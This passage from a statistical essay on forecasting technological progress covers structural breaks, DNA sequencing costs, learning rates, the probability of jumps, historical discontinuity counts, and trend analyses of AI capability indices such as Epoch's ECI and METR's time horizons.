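| 20 | 5 | 17 |
| 15 | 6 | 23 |
| 5 | 20 | Never |

These figures assume that shocks are independent from year to year. If 25% of each shock carries over into the next year, the four years in the first row become about six, and if 63% carries over, they become nearly eight.

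For other technologies, the time needed to detect a break depends on the ratio of volatility (K) to drift (μ). If the date of the break and the old drift are known, a doubling of the drift takes 4(K/μ)² years to reach two standard errors. That is one year for transistors, about six and a half for solar modules and 53 for primary aluminium.

A forecaster who thinks drifts rarely change should wait even longer. In the first example, each year at the new drift multiplies the odds in favour of a change by about e^0.5, or 1.65. If the odds were 10 to 1 against a change beforehand, four typical years bring them to about 10 to 7 against. The same arithmetic applies to a claim that AI progress has recently sped up.

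If volatility doubles, the increase takes about five years to reach two standard errors. But a single jump can double the estimate over those five years even if the underlying volatility hasn't changed. This happens when one yearly change is four standard deviations and the other four are typical.

### Searching for several breaks

A record spanning decades may contain more than one break. The usual method, developed by the economists Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron, fits separate parameters to each period between breaks and chooses the break dates that minimise the sum of squared errors. It then tests whether adding another break improves the fit by more than chance would.

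The number of ways to place breaks grows quickly with the length of the record. If each period must last at least five years, a record of 15 annual changes allows six positions for one break and only one placement of two breaks, which divides it into three five-year periods. A record of 30 changes allows 21 positions for one break and 136 placements of two.

*Testing for Structural Breaks in Small Samples* (Antoshin, Berg and Souto, 2008) notes that Bai and Perron found in simulations that their method was reliable in large samples but not in small ones, where the rate of false alarms and the chance of finding real breaks differ substantially from what the theory predicts. It recommends simulating series that match the data and using them to set new thresholds each time. This corrects the false alarms, but it can't make up for the lack of information in a short record.

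Even 100 observations are often too few to detect a structural break when its date is unknown. El-Shagi and Giesen (2010), in *Testing for Structural Breaks at Unknown Time*, simulated series of that length with a break exactly in the middle. They considered breaks just large enough to be significant at a given level if the researcher knew the date. Without the date, even the best tests found such breaks less than 40% of the time at the same level. An older test, which checks whether the sum of forecast errors drifts too far from zero, did much worse. With a 10% false-alarm rate, it found only a quarter of the largest breaks they tried, which would have been significant at the 0.1% level with a known date.

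Technology records are much shorter, so breaks have to be larger to stand out. If a break falls in the middle of 40 annual changes, the drift has to change by 0.63 times the volatility for the difference to reach two standard errors, and by 0.95 times to reach three. With 15 annual changes, it has to change by 1.0 and 1.5 times the volatility. For solar modules, 1.5 times the volatility is a change of 0.24, which is twice the drift.

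El-Shagi and Giesen also found that heavy-tailed noise significantly affects every test they studied. This is a serious problem here because heavy tails are the main alternative to a structural break as an explanation for a jump. If the price of solar modules halves in one year and falls at its usual rate in four others, the average log change over the five years is −0.236, nearly twice the normal drift. The jump looks like a faster drift until many ordinary years bring the average back toward normal.

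### The fall in DNA sequencing costs

The most dramatic change in Farmer and Lafond's data is in the cost of sequencing a human-sized genome. The US National Human Genome Research Institute collected the figures from the sequencing centres it funds. Around the start of 2008, those centres switched to a second generation of machines, which read huge numbers of DNA fragments in parallel.

| Year (September to 2002, then October) | Cost per genome | Log change |
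|---|---|---|
| 2001 | $95 million | – |
| 2002 | $61 million | −0.44 |
| 2003 | $40 million | −0.43 |
| 2004 | $19 million | −0.77 |
| 2005 | $14 million | −0.29 |
| 2006 | $10 million | −0.28 |
| 2007 | $7.1 million | −0.38 |
| 2008 | $343,000 | −3.04 |
| 2009 | $70,300 | −1.58 |
| 2010 | $29,100 | −0.88 |
| 2011 | $7,740 | −1.32 |
| 2012 | $6,620 | −0.16 |
| 2013 | $5,100 | −0.26 |

The changes average −0.82, with a standard deviation of 0.83. Farmer and Lafond's drift is −0.84 because they also adjust for inflation.

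Up to 2007 the drift was −0.43 and the volatility 0.18. The 2008 fall exceeded that drift by 2.6 log units, which is 14 standard deviations and equal to six years of progress at the earlier rate. Even allowing for the uncertainty in estimating both figures from only six changes, Gaussian shocks would produce an improvement that large about once in 50,000 years, so ordinary noise is a very poor explanation.

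In October 2008, nobody could have told from the costs alone whether this was a tail event or a structural break. If it was a single jump and the old drift still held, a genome should have cost about $222,000 a year later. If −3.04 was the new drift, it should have cost about $16,000. The actual cost was about $70,000, roughly halfway between the two on a logarithmic scale.

With the full record, it is possible to compare several descriptions:

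| Description | Drift in ordinary years | Log changes in the exceptional years | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| No break | −0.82 | – | 7.58 |
| New drift from 2008 onwards | −0.43 | −1.21 a year | 5.77 |
| One jump in 2008 | −0.62 | −3.04 | 2.21 |
| A jump in 2008 and a faster drift in 2009–2011 | −0.38 | −3.04, then −1.26 a year | 0.49 |

A single jump fits much better than a lasting change in drift, partly because it is constructed to match 2008 exactly. The last description fits best, but some of that improvement is automatic because it uses three drifts and chosen dates to fit 12 numbers.

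The order of the changes is better evidence against a lone draw from a heavy tail. The three fastest of the other 11 changes came in the three years right after the jump, which would happen one time in 165 if the order were random. That figure somewhat overstates the strength of the evidence, because the choice of three years came from looking at the data. Carry-over could also explain 2009. With a carry-over of 63%, the expected surplus in 2009 from the 2008 surplus alone would be about 1.2, and the actual surplus was 1.15. But in that model a shock affects only one later year, so 2010 and 2011 need another explanation.

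A permanently faster drift doesn't fit the data either, because the decline slowed after October 2011. Extending the drift of the previous four years from that date gives a forecast of about $255 per genome two years later, when the actual cost was $5,100. The pre-2008 drift gives about $3,300, which is much closer. From 2013 the cost fell by an average of about 23% a year, more slowly than before 2008, and reached $525 in May 2022.

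The episode was therefore a faster drift that lasted about four years and left costs permanently lower. In October 2011, a genome cost about 160 times less than it would have under the old drift. Someone who looked at costs once a decade would see one enormous jump. The quarterly figures show ten successive falls of at least 30% each, up to April 2010, rather than a single jump. How often researchers measure a technology can determine whether they find a jump or a change in drift.

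### Learning rates that change

Some energy researchers do find lasting changes of pace, but in the learning rate, which is measured per doubling of production, not per year. Smith, Wei and Sohn (2015), in *Retrospective North American CFL Experience Curve Analysis and Correlation to Deployment Programs*, studied the price of compact fluorescent lamps (CFLs) from 1990 to 2007. They fitted a line that can bend:

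log price = a + bX + c × max(X − C, 0)

Here X is the logarithm of cumulative production, C is the point where the line bends, and c is the change in slope. They tried many values of C, kept those where c was statistically significant, and chose the one with the smallest squared error. They then repeated the search for two bends.

Adding a bend always reduces the error, so they compared the models using the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which penalizes each extra parameter. Lower values are better.

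| Market | AIC, no bend | AIC, one bend | AIC, two bends | Learning rates in the chosen model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | −46.9 | −89.4 | −89.0 | 20.9%, then 51.4% from 1998 |
| North America | −19.5 | −63.3 | −90.1 | 22.3%, then 79.2% from 1998, then −1.0% from 2005 |

At the same growth in production, the change in the global learning rate makes prices fall about three times as fast in log units. For the world market, the one-bend and two-bend models are almost tied, since the difference of 0.4 between them corresponds to odds of only about 1.2 to 1. But their forecasts differ, as Smith and colleagues point out, because the second bend reduces the learning rate after 2005. With one bend, another doubling of production would halve the price. If prices had levelled off, as the North American curve indicates, another doubling would hardly change the price.

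The timing of the 1998 bend is also suspicious, because the production data change around then. In 1997, one of the three global sources switches from recorded sales to estimates based on Chinese production, and another ends in 1998. The researchers had no North American figures for 1998 and 1999, so they interpolated between two sources. North America's share of world sales falls from about 20% in the first source to 7% in the second. If the second source undercounts sales, the estimated learning rate after 1998 is too high, because the same fall in price appears to come from less production.

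Even with perfect data, this method finds bends too easily. It tests each candidate bend as if the researchers had known its position in advance, and it assumes that prices scatter independently around the line. If prices instead follow a random walk, they drift away from any straight line for years at a time, and a bend will often fit those years well.

Wei, Smith and Sohn (2017), in *Non-constant learning rates in retrospective experience curve analyses*, extended the approach to six energy technologies. The learning rate rose in five of them, including residential solar power and two kinds of lamp ballast, which control the current in fluorescent lights. The paper links all five increases at least partly to government standards and incentives. An earlier report on the work, with the same title, found an increase in five of eight technologies. All eight had a known history of government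 standards and incentives, so the study has no comparison group to show how often learning rates rise without them.

Drift can change even when the learning rate doesn't. If cumulative production starts growing twice as fast and the learning rate stays constant, the drift doubles. Drift can also change gradually without a break in any component, as with wind power.

### Short pauses and slow acceleration

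Mistaking a temporary change for a lasting one can cause large errors in forecasts of how fast technologies spread. In *The need for better statistical testing in data-driven energy technology modeling*, Baumgärtner, Way and colleagues (2024) examined models that fit S-curves to the growth of solar and wind power. Wind grew more slowly from 2012 to 2019. In S-curves fitted during those years, the slowdown appeared as the approach to a ceiling, so the curves substantially underestimated growth after 2020. A 2017 study projected that solar and wind capacity would level off at about 1.8 terawatts in 2030, but capacity had already reached 2.4 terawatts by 2023.

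Baumgärtner and colleagues also tested a method for deciding whether a country has passed its fastest growth in solar or wind. It classified Finland's wind power as past that point before 2010, not past it from 2011 to 2017, and past it again from 2018. On average, each extra year of data moved the estimated date of fastest wind growth 0.6 years later, whereas the estimated date of a real turning point should stay roughly the same as new data arrive.

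They attribute much of the false confidence to the assumption that deviations from a curve are independent, when they persist for years. They recommend testing models on data not used to build them and accepting that some questions can't be answered yet. Their examples mostly concern adoption rather than cost, but the same problem affects any search for a bend in a short series whose deviations persist. Baumgärtner (2025), in *Dynamic models for clean energy technology diffusion and improvement*, adds that extrapolating past cost trends has been more accurate than forecasts that assumed a future break.

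The opposite mistake is to miss a change because it is gradual. According to Farmer and Lafond, studies of computers by William Nordhaus in 2007 and by Nagy and others in 2011 found that progress accelerated over long periods. They suggest that a constant rate of improvement may be a reasonable approximation only for about 50 years or less.

Shorter records would miss this, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose the drift rises by 0.0025 every year and the volatility is 0.10. Over 40 years, the average drift in the second half exceeds that in the first by 0.05, or 1.6 standard errors, which could easily be chance. Over 100 years, the difference is 0.125, or more than six standard errors. Neither record has a sudden break, although a search restricted to sudden breaks would probably report one in the longer record.

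### Breaks already counted in the errors

Farmer and Lafond respond to worries about structural breaks by arguing that their hindcasts cover the breaks in their data, so the measured forecast errors already include the errors those breaks caused.

DNA sequencing shows how much one event can affect the average forecast error. A forecast made in October 2007 from the five previous changes misses the 2008 cost by 12.9 times the estimated volatility, which is about 167 when squared. Averaged over all 684 one-year forecasts, this miss adds 0.24 to the mean squared error, a tenth of the 2.4 expected if shocks were independent and Gaussian.

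This is a good answer for someone who forecasts many similar technologies and has no special information about any of them. Breaks will affect some of the forecasts, and the error range allows for them at roughly the rate they occurred in the past.

It is much weaker as evidence that breaks are rare. Suppose solar's drift doubles on the day of a forecast based on five changes. Ten years later, the forecast price would be about 3.4 times the actual price, but this error is only 1.4 times the typical one, so it would not stand out. If every technology's drift doubled about once a century, the 949 annual changes would contain nine or ten such breaks. For technologies like solar, the breaks would raise the mean squared error of these ten-year forecasts by only about a tenth, and a slightly higher carry-over would account for the difference.

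The answer also does not cover kinds of breaks that are missing from the sample. The chemical records end before the 1973 oil shock, and the significance filter removed nuclear power. DNA sequencing, which had the largest break, accounts for only 28 of the 6,391 forecasts, so a slightly different choice of technologies could have left it out.

The average error is also a poor guide just after a jump, when a forecaster most needs to know whether the drift has changed. Farmer and Lafond's method adapts, because a jump raises the estimated volatility. In October 2008, the five latest changes gave a drift of −0.95 and a volatility of 1.18. Their simplest formula would then have predicted a cost of about $2,900 for October 2013, reasonably close to the actual $5,100. But the range within one standard deviation of that forecast was about $70 to $120,000.

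## How a fitted distribution becomes a probability of a jump

To calculate the chance of a jump from a volatility and a distribution of shocks, a forecaster chooses a measure and a jump size, converts the size into standard deviations, and finds the probability of a yearly shock at least that large. The forecaster must then adjust the result for errors in the estimated drift and volatility, for the number of years and measures, and for the possibility that the process itself changes.

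The measure should be chosen before any jump happens, because an event that is an enormous jump on one measure can fail to show up on another. The first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, took 16 hours to send 98 words. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) points out that a ship would still have been faster for a message of more than about 1,400 words. For a 140-character message, AI Impacts counts the cable as 2,085 years of progress.

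### The chance of a jump in one year

Take a technology with a drift of 0.1 in absolute value, close to solar's, for which Farmer and Lafond's fitted line gives a volatility of 0.096. Three years of progress beyond the drift is then 3.1 standard deviations and ten years is 10.4. If shocks are Gaussian, the chance of exceeding z standard deviations is the usual tail probability. For the two heavier-tailed distributions, scaled to the same variance, the chances are:

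Laplace: ½ e^(−√2·z)

Student t, 3 degrees of freedom: ½ − (1/π)(arctan z + z/(1 + z²))

| Jump beyond the drift | Extra improvement | Gaussian | Laplace | Student t, 3 degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 1.35-fold | 0.0009 | 0.006 | 0.006 |
| 5 years | 1.65-fold | 10^−7 | 0.0003 | 0.0014 |
| 10 years | 2.7-fold | 10^−25 | 2 × 10^−7 | 2 × 10^−4 |
| 100 years | 22,000-fold | 10^−2359 | 5 × 10^−65 | 2 × 10^−7 |

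The two heavier-tailed distributions give a three-year jump about seven times the probability the Gaussian gives it, but their probabilities for a ten-year jump differ by a factor of about 900.

The calculation can also start from a probability and give the size of the jump. A jump with a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 equals 3.0 years of progress under the Gaussian, 4.2 under the Laplace and 5.7 under the Student t. These figures are close enough to each other for most planning. At 1 in a million, they are 4.6, 8.9 and 57 years.

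### When five changes are all there is

The table assumes that the forecaster knows the drift and volatility exactly. If both come from m past changes and shocks are Gaussian, the forecaster should divide z by √(1 + 1/m) and use a Student t distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom, as in Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts. Suppose the estimates happen to be 0.1 and 0.096:

| Past changes | Chance of a 3-year jump | Chance of a 10-year jump |
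|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.023 | 3 × 10^−4 |
| 14 | 0.005 | 8 × 10^−8 |
| 40 | 0.002 | 6 × 10^−13 |
| Drift and volatility known | 0.0009 | 10^−25 |

A Gaussian model fitted to five changes gives a ten-year jump a higher probability than the heavy-tailed Student t does with known parameters. Nearly all of that probability comes from the possibility that the true volatility is much higher than the estimate. If the true volatility were 0.30, five changes would give an estimate of 0.096 or less about 2% of the time, and a ten-year jump would be only 3.3 standard deviations.

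*On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman 2009) shows that this is a general problem. Uncertainty about a parameter that scales the shocks fattens the tail of a forecast, even after the forecaster has used all the available data. The estimated probability of an event far outside past experience then depends heavily on what the forecaster believed before seeing the data. Weitzman's example is the warming caused by doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. The best estimate was 3°C, but the average of 22 studies gave about a 5% chance of more than 7°C.

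A forecaster can base some of that prior belief on the records of other technologies. The slower technologies in Farmer and Lafond's sample have volatilities of up to about 0.15. If the forecaster is confident that a new technology is no more volatile than that, the Gaussian chance of a ten-year jump is at most about 6 × 10^−10, even with only five past changes. The figure of 3 × 10^−4 mostly reflects how little a forecaster can learn from five changes alone, so it shouldn't count as evidence that technologies jump that often.

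### More years and more measures

If q is the yearly chance of a jump, the chance of at least one in n years across k independent measures is:

1 − (1 − q)^(nk)

The chance of a three-year jump in one measure over ten years is 0.9% under the Gaussian and about 6% under either the Student t or the Laplace. With twenty measures, it rises to 16% under the Gaussian and about 70% under the other two. Someone who watches twenty measures for a decade should therefore expect to see a jump of this size unless shocks are close to Gaussian. The chance of seeing a ten-year jump in those twenty measures over the decade is 3.6% under the Student t and 0.004% under the Laplace.

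Real measures are rarely independent. The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, broke both the passenger and the military payload speed records, and AI Impacts' 88 discontinuities came from only 63 events. If twenty measures always move together, someone watching all of them is no more likely to see a jump than someone watching one.

Errors in estimated parameters are also shared across years. If a technology's volatility is higher than a forecaster thinks, jumps are more likely in every year, so they tend to cluster in some possible histories. For a fixed forecast, multiplying the one-year chance by the number of years still gives the right expected number of jumps, but it overstates the chance of at least one.

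### Adding a chance of a break

All these figures assume that the process stays the same. Let p be the yearly chance of a structural break, and b the share of breaks that bring a jump of at least the chosen size. The chance of a jump becomes:

(1 − p)q + pb

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, apply a formula of the same form to scientific arguments that might be wrong. In their example, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe in that case, the total is just over one in a million, almost all of it from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

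The same thing happens to a ten-year jump:

| Distribution of ordinary shocks | No breaks | One large enough break per 10,000 years | One large enough break per 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 10^−25 | 0.0001 | 0.001 |
| Laplace | 2 × 10^−7 | 0.0001 | 0.001 |
| Student t, 3 degrees of freedom | 0.0002 | 0.0003 | 0.0012 |

Under the Gaussian, breaks would account for most of the chance of the jump even if one large enough came only once in ten billion years. Under the Laplace, they would do so if they came more often than once in five million years, and under the Student t, more often than once in about 5,400 years. Breaks matter much less for a three-year jump. One large enough break per 10,000 years raises the Gaussian chance from 0.0009 to 0.0010 and barely changes the other two.

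Ord and colleagues argue that when a model gives an extremely low probability, almost any alternative gives a higher one, so doubts about the model should raise the estimate. They accept that doubts could as easily lower a moderate probability. Their argument works for the chance of a ten-year jump under a Gaussian, but it is weaker for the Student t, whose tail may already be too heavy.

Nobody knows p. If the 2008 fall in DNA sequencing costs, worth six years of progress, is the only break that large in Farmer and Lafond's 949 annual changes, the estimated rate is about 1 in 950 a year, with a 95% confidence range of 1 in 170 to about 1 in 37,000. Even a database of that size with no breaks would only rule out rates above about 1 in 300.

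Adding p can also count the same events twice. A heavy-tailed distribution fitted to data that include the sequencing jump already allows for some breaks, so adding p makes sense only for kinds of breaks that the data lack.

The mixture also helps to interpret a jump after it has happened, though the interpretation depends largely on the tail the forecaster assumes for ordinary shocks. If breaks large enough to produce a ten-year jump occur once per 10,000 years and ordinary shocks follow a Laplace distribution, a ten-year jump is about 500 times as likely to be a break as an ordinary shock. If ordinary shocks instead follow the Student t, the jump is almost twice as likely to be an ordinary shock as a break.

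### AI Impacts' counts

Historical counts of jumps provide a rough check on these probabilities. AI Impacts examined 38 trends and recorded every discontinuity, meaning an improvement that came at least ten years ahead of the previous trend. Its researchers call a discontinuity robust if they judge that it clearly departs from a well-established trend.

| Type of discontinuity | Number | Trends with at least one |
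|---|---|---|
| At least 10 years | 88 | 20 |
| At least 100 years | 39 | 15 |
| Robust, at least 10 years | 20 | 16 |
| Robust, at least 100 years | 14 | 12 |

Ten events produced the 14 large robust discontinuities. The events include the Pyramid of Djoser, the steamship *Great Eastern*, two telegraph cables, nuclear weapons and the first intercontinental ballistic missile. On average, these discontinuities accounted for 14% of a trend's total progress.

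The robust cases look more like rare, independent events than the full list does. If the 14 robust discontinuities fell at random on 38 equally likely trends, we would expect about 12 trends to have at least one and about two to have several. The actual numbers are 12 and two. If all 88 discontinuities fell at random, we would expect only about four trends to have none, but 18 have none. The less certain cases are concentrated in a few trends, such as structure heights and warship sizes, so many of them may reflect how those trends behave or how AI Impacts measured them. This is only a rough test, because the trends differ in length and share some events.

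AI Impacts gives two very different yearly rates. One is 0.001 large robust discontinuities per trend per year, or one per trend every thousand years. This is an average of the individual trends' rates, so a short trend counts as much as a long one. If one trend has a single jump in 50 years and another has none in 5,000, the average of their rates is 1 in 100 a year, but pooling the years gives 1 in 5,050.

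The other rate, about 0.0002 a year, pools all the years and all the discontinuities. For 88 discontinuities, that implies roughly 440,000 trend-years, far more than recorded history could contain, so most of those years must be prehistoric, with almost no data, as AI Impacts warns. The rate of 0.001 is more useful for modern technologies, but AI Impacts regards its counts as a loose upper bound for similar trends because it looked for trends with discontinuities.

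### Sempere's 50 technologies

A list of technologies not chosen for their jumps should avoid much of this bias. Sempere (2020), in *Techprior database broad vs specific categories*, assessed 50 technologies with Wikipedia articles on their history, from ceramics to nanotechnology. Nineteen probably had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one, and 18 probably had none. Sempere classed 12 of the probable or possible discontinuities as big, including those in printing, aviation and aluminium.

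To estimate a yearly rate, Sempere took the 12 technologies with a big discontinuity and counted the years to the first one from 1750, or from the start of the technology if that was later. This excluded printing, whose discontinuity came in about 1450. The other 11 took 88 years on average, which suggests a rate of about 1% a year for technologies that have a big discontinuity at some point. Sempere guessed that a third of the 12 would qualify as large and robust by AI Impacts' standards. That is four of the 50 technologies, or roughly 10%, and multiplying by 1% gives a prior of 0.1% a year.

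The 1% is too high as a general rate because it is based only on waits that ended in a big discontinuity. Those waits total 969 years across 11 technologies, but the 38 technologies without a big discontinuity add roughly 8,600 years between 1750 and 2020. That makes 11 big discontinuities in about 9,500 technology-years, or 1 in 870 a year. If a third are large and robust, the rate for those is about 0.04% a year, less than half of Sempere's prior.

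These rates are imprecise. Even if every judgement is right, the 95% range for big discontinuities is about 1 in 480 to 1 in 1,700 a year, because there are only 11 events. Sempere also judged which discontinuities were "big" without using a fixed number of years as a cutoff, so the label has no exact equivalent in standard deviations.

### Why the counts are so much higher

Both counts suggest that very large jumps happen about once in a thousand years per technology, or somewhat less often. Taken at face value, this rate is incompatible with the Gaussian, and even the Student t gives a hundred-year jump a probability of only 2 × 10^−7. But the counts and the calculations measure different things, and several of the differences bias the comparison in the same direction.

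**Selection of trends** explains part of the gap. Correcting for it would bring AI Impacts' rate down to the Student t's chance of a hundred-year jump only if AI Impacts' 38 trends contained all the large robust discontinuities in a collection of some 200,000 trends. Selection on that scale is hard to believe, especially since Sempere's list gives a fairly similar rate without it.

However, Sempere's list has its own bias, because a technology could qualify through a jump in any measure, such as price, speed or accuracy. Three of the 12 big discontinuities, including the polymerase chain reaction (a method for copying DNA), also came when the technology was invented. A performance curve for the technology itself could not show such a jump, because it had no earlier trend.

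**Sparse records** make ten-year jumps much more likely. In AI Impacts' trends, about 1.4% of new data points are large robust discontinuities, compared with 0.1% of years, which suggests that the points are typically around 14 years apart. The sum of 14 yearly shocks has a standard deviation √14 times that of a single shock. With a volatility of 0.096, a ten-year jump is therefore 2.8 standard deviations, and Gaussian shocks would produce one at about 1 in 370 data points. If the forecaster estimated the drift from only 14 earlier changes, the figure rises to about 1 in 40.

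This could explain many of the ten-year discontinuities without any heavy tail. It can't explain the hundred-year ones. If the drift is known, a hundred-year jump across the same gap would still be about 28 standard deviations. There are also too many large discontinuities for the Student t. With its tail, fewer than one in 900 jumps of at least ten years should exceed a hundred years, but 39 of AI Impacts' 88 do.

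**Slow trends** account for some of these. When progress has nearly stopped, a small improvement can equal a century or more of progress at the earlier rate. Rouen Cathedral became the tallest existing freestanding structure in 1876, and AI Impacts counts it as more than a century of progress, although it was only about four metres taller than the previous record holder, St Nikolai in Hamburg.

The measured size of a jump also depends on the assumed shape of the trend. Grace finds that the *Great Eastern*, which weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, was around 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in the size of warships. But the growth rate of warships had been rising, and the ship was only 11 to 13 years ahead of a curve that allows for this.

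**The type of measure** makes a large difference too. AI Impacts separates product features, such as the size of a ship, from product performance, which is closer to the product's purpose, such as the amount of cotton a worker can clean in a day. Its 16 trends in product features average 4.6 discontinuities each. Its six trends in product performance average 0.3, and none of those discontinuities equals a hundred years of progress at the previous rate. Builders can sacrifice other qualities to set a record in one feature. Germany's Paris Gun in the First World War, for example, sent shells to a great height but had a small payload and poor accuracy. Unit costs leave less room for such trade-offs, so the rate for product performance is probably a better guide to jumps in unit costs, although it comes from only six trends.

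Some jumps remain after these discounts. Explosives took about a thousand years to go from half to twice the power of TNT per unit weight, and the first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. That is a jump of 7.7 log units, or 80 standard deviations at a volatility of 0.096. It is better described as a break than as an extreme draw from the fitted distribution, because it depended on a newly discovered source of energy, a project costing about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, and a chain reaction that needs a critical mass.

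Other jumps came from smooth progress that crossed a threshold. Aeroplanes got faster for years without affecting the transatlantic speed record, because none could fly the roughly 1,600 miles without stopping. When one could, it was about four times as fast as the best ocean liner. Grace argues that a forecaster could have predicted the similar jump from ballistic missiles, since a missile has to travel at thousands of knots to cross an ocean. In cases like these, the underlying trends are a better guide than any constant value of p.

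To apply the counts to another technology, a forecaster also has to decide whether jumps stay the same size across technologies in years of progress or in log units. The Pyramid of Djoser, the *Great Eastern* and the first non-stop transatlantic flight each improved on their predecessors by a factor of four to five, or 1.4 to 1.6 log units. For a technology with a drift of 0.1, that improvement equals about 15 years of progress. If such jumps kept their size in years, each would have to be at least a 22,000-fold improvement in that technology. No event on AI Impacts' list of ten supports a jump that large, except perhaps in an unusual measure.

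Log units are therefore the safer choice, and they bring the counts much closer to the heavy-tailed calculation. Most of the ten events improved their measure by a factor of about 2.7 or more, and a factor of 2.7 is ten years of progress at a drift of 0.1. The Student t gives a jump of that size a 0.02% chance each year. AI Impacts' rate is 0.1%, which is probably an overestimate. For a technology with this drift, a yearly chance between 0.01% and 0.1% seems reasonable, or roughly 0.1% to 1% over a decade.

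## What AI capability records add, and whether the historical fits carry over

Estimating the chance of a jump in AI requires a performance curve with measurable drift and volatility. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, and METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, each publish such a curve. Both curves are much shorter than the records for solar modules or transistors.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

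A single benchmark, or standard test, rarely stays useful for long, because early models score near zero and later ones near 100%. Epoch AI therefore combines 41 benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI uses a formula from educational testing, where it allows comparisons between students who sat different exams:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope, which sets how quickly scores rise with capability. Epoch estimates all three from benchmark scores alone, then fixes the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

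The index does not need a log transform, because each extra point already multiplies the odds of success on a benchmark by e^α, where α is the benchmark's slope. A 14-point increase multiplies the odds by about 19 on ARC-AGI (α = 0.21) but only by about 3 on WeirdML (α = 0.08).

The current trend is also 14 points a year, based on a straight line that Epoch AI fitted to the 13 models that set records between September 2024 and June 2026. OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer, in September 2024. Earlier kinds of model had improved by about 6 points a year. The standard deviation of the 13 records around the line is about 1.2 points, or one month of progress.

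Taking the best score on 12 November each year turns the index into an annual series:

| Year | Best model | ECI | Gain in the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-4 | 126 | – |
| 2024 | o1-mini | 137 | 10 |
| 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 150 | 14 |
| 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 174 | 24 |

The last score comes from Epoch AI's newsletter *The Epoch Brief - November 11, 2026*. The previous record was GPT-6 Astra's 169, so the step was 5 points, or just over four months of progress at the trend rate. Of the 12 earlier steps between reasoning-model records, only the 6-point step to o1 in December 2024 was larger.

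The trend line had reached about 168 when Anthropic released Fable 5.2, so the model was 6 points, or five months, ahead. This lead is five times the usual deviation. If the 13 earlier scores were exact and scattered independently around the line, the chance of a lead that large would be less than 1 in 1,000.

But the scores are not exact. Epoch's 90% prediction interval for the release date, which allows for errors in both the scores and the trend, runs from 164.4 to 173.9. A score of 174 is at the upper edge, so a score that high or higher had roughly a 1 in 20 chance. Treating the index as a random walk from June 2026 gives a similar chance, about 6%. Epoch also revises its scores, which adds a little more doubt. Gemini 3 Pro has a score of 154.0 in an earlier data set and 153.1 in the September 2026 data.

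Over the whole year, the surplus is still small. The gain of 24 points exceeded the drift by about 9.5 points, or two-thirds of a year of progress. If the year starts six days later, when Gemini 3 Pro was already out, the surplus falls to half a year. Under the old trend of 6 points a year, the year's gain would count as a jump of nearly three years.

### METR's time horizons

METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a human expert. It fits a curve to each model's chance of success at tasks of different lengths, as described in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which that curve crosses 50%, so it measures task difficulty, not how long the model works. Most of the tasks involve software.

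Time horizons grow by a roughly constant percentage, so their logarithm is the natural measure. METR (2026) estimated a doubling time of 131 days since 2023, with a 95% interval of 107 to 161 days. This is a drift of 1.9 log units a year, or about a sevenfold increase. The table compares that trend with four models from METR's list:

| Model | Release | Time horizon (minutes) | Doublings since the row above | Doublings on trend |
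|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 | – | – |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

The largest surplus, o3's, is about 0.6 doublings, or less than three months of progress. METR's choice of tasks matters about as much. When METR revised its test suite, GPT-5's time horizon rose by 55%, also equivalent to nearly three months of progress, although the model was the same. The interval for Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes, which is equivalent to nine months of progress.

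METR warned in May 2026 that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. It added much longer tasks for its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports a horizon of about a working week for GPT-6 Astra and a doubling time of 3.6 months. Forty hours is 7.5 times the horizon of Opus 4.5, or 2.9 doublings in roughly ten months, while the trend of one doubling every 131 days predicts 2.3. That puts GPT-6 Astra less than three months ahead of the trend, about as far as o3 was, though this comparison is rough because the tasks changed.

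The growth rate is better established than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for errors in the human completion times. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a plausible systematic error in the human completion times could raise or lower all the horizons by a factor of 2.3. An error shared by all models would not create a false jump between them.

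### Tests for acceleration

Epoch AI first looked for breaks in both series by allowing a single change of pace at an unknown date. It found that the ECI sped up by 90% in April 2024, from about 8 points a year to 15, and that METR's time horizons sped up by 40% in October 2024. It warned that scores for models from before 2023 are highly uncertain.

The method came from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper on which the index is based. Epoch AI acknowledges that real accelerations may be more gradual than a single breakpoint implies.

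Epoch's second analysis, *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), compared how well eight curves predicted later data. They included a straight line, a line with one bend, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, and a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. Epoch fitted each curve to the data up to some date, measured its errors on the next six months of data, then added one more observation and repeated the test.

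Progress sped up on three of the four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizons and an index of mathematics benchmarks. Across those three, separate lines for reasoning models and other models did best. Reasoning models had a one-off gain and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. The fourth measure, built from WeirdML, showed no acceleration, but it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. WeirdML also allows models only five attempts and no outside tools.

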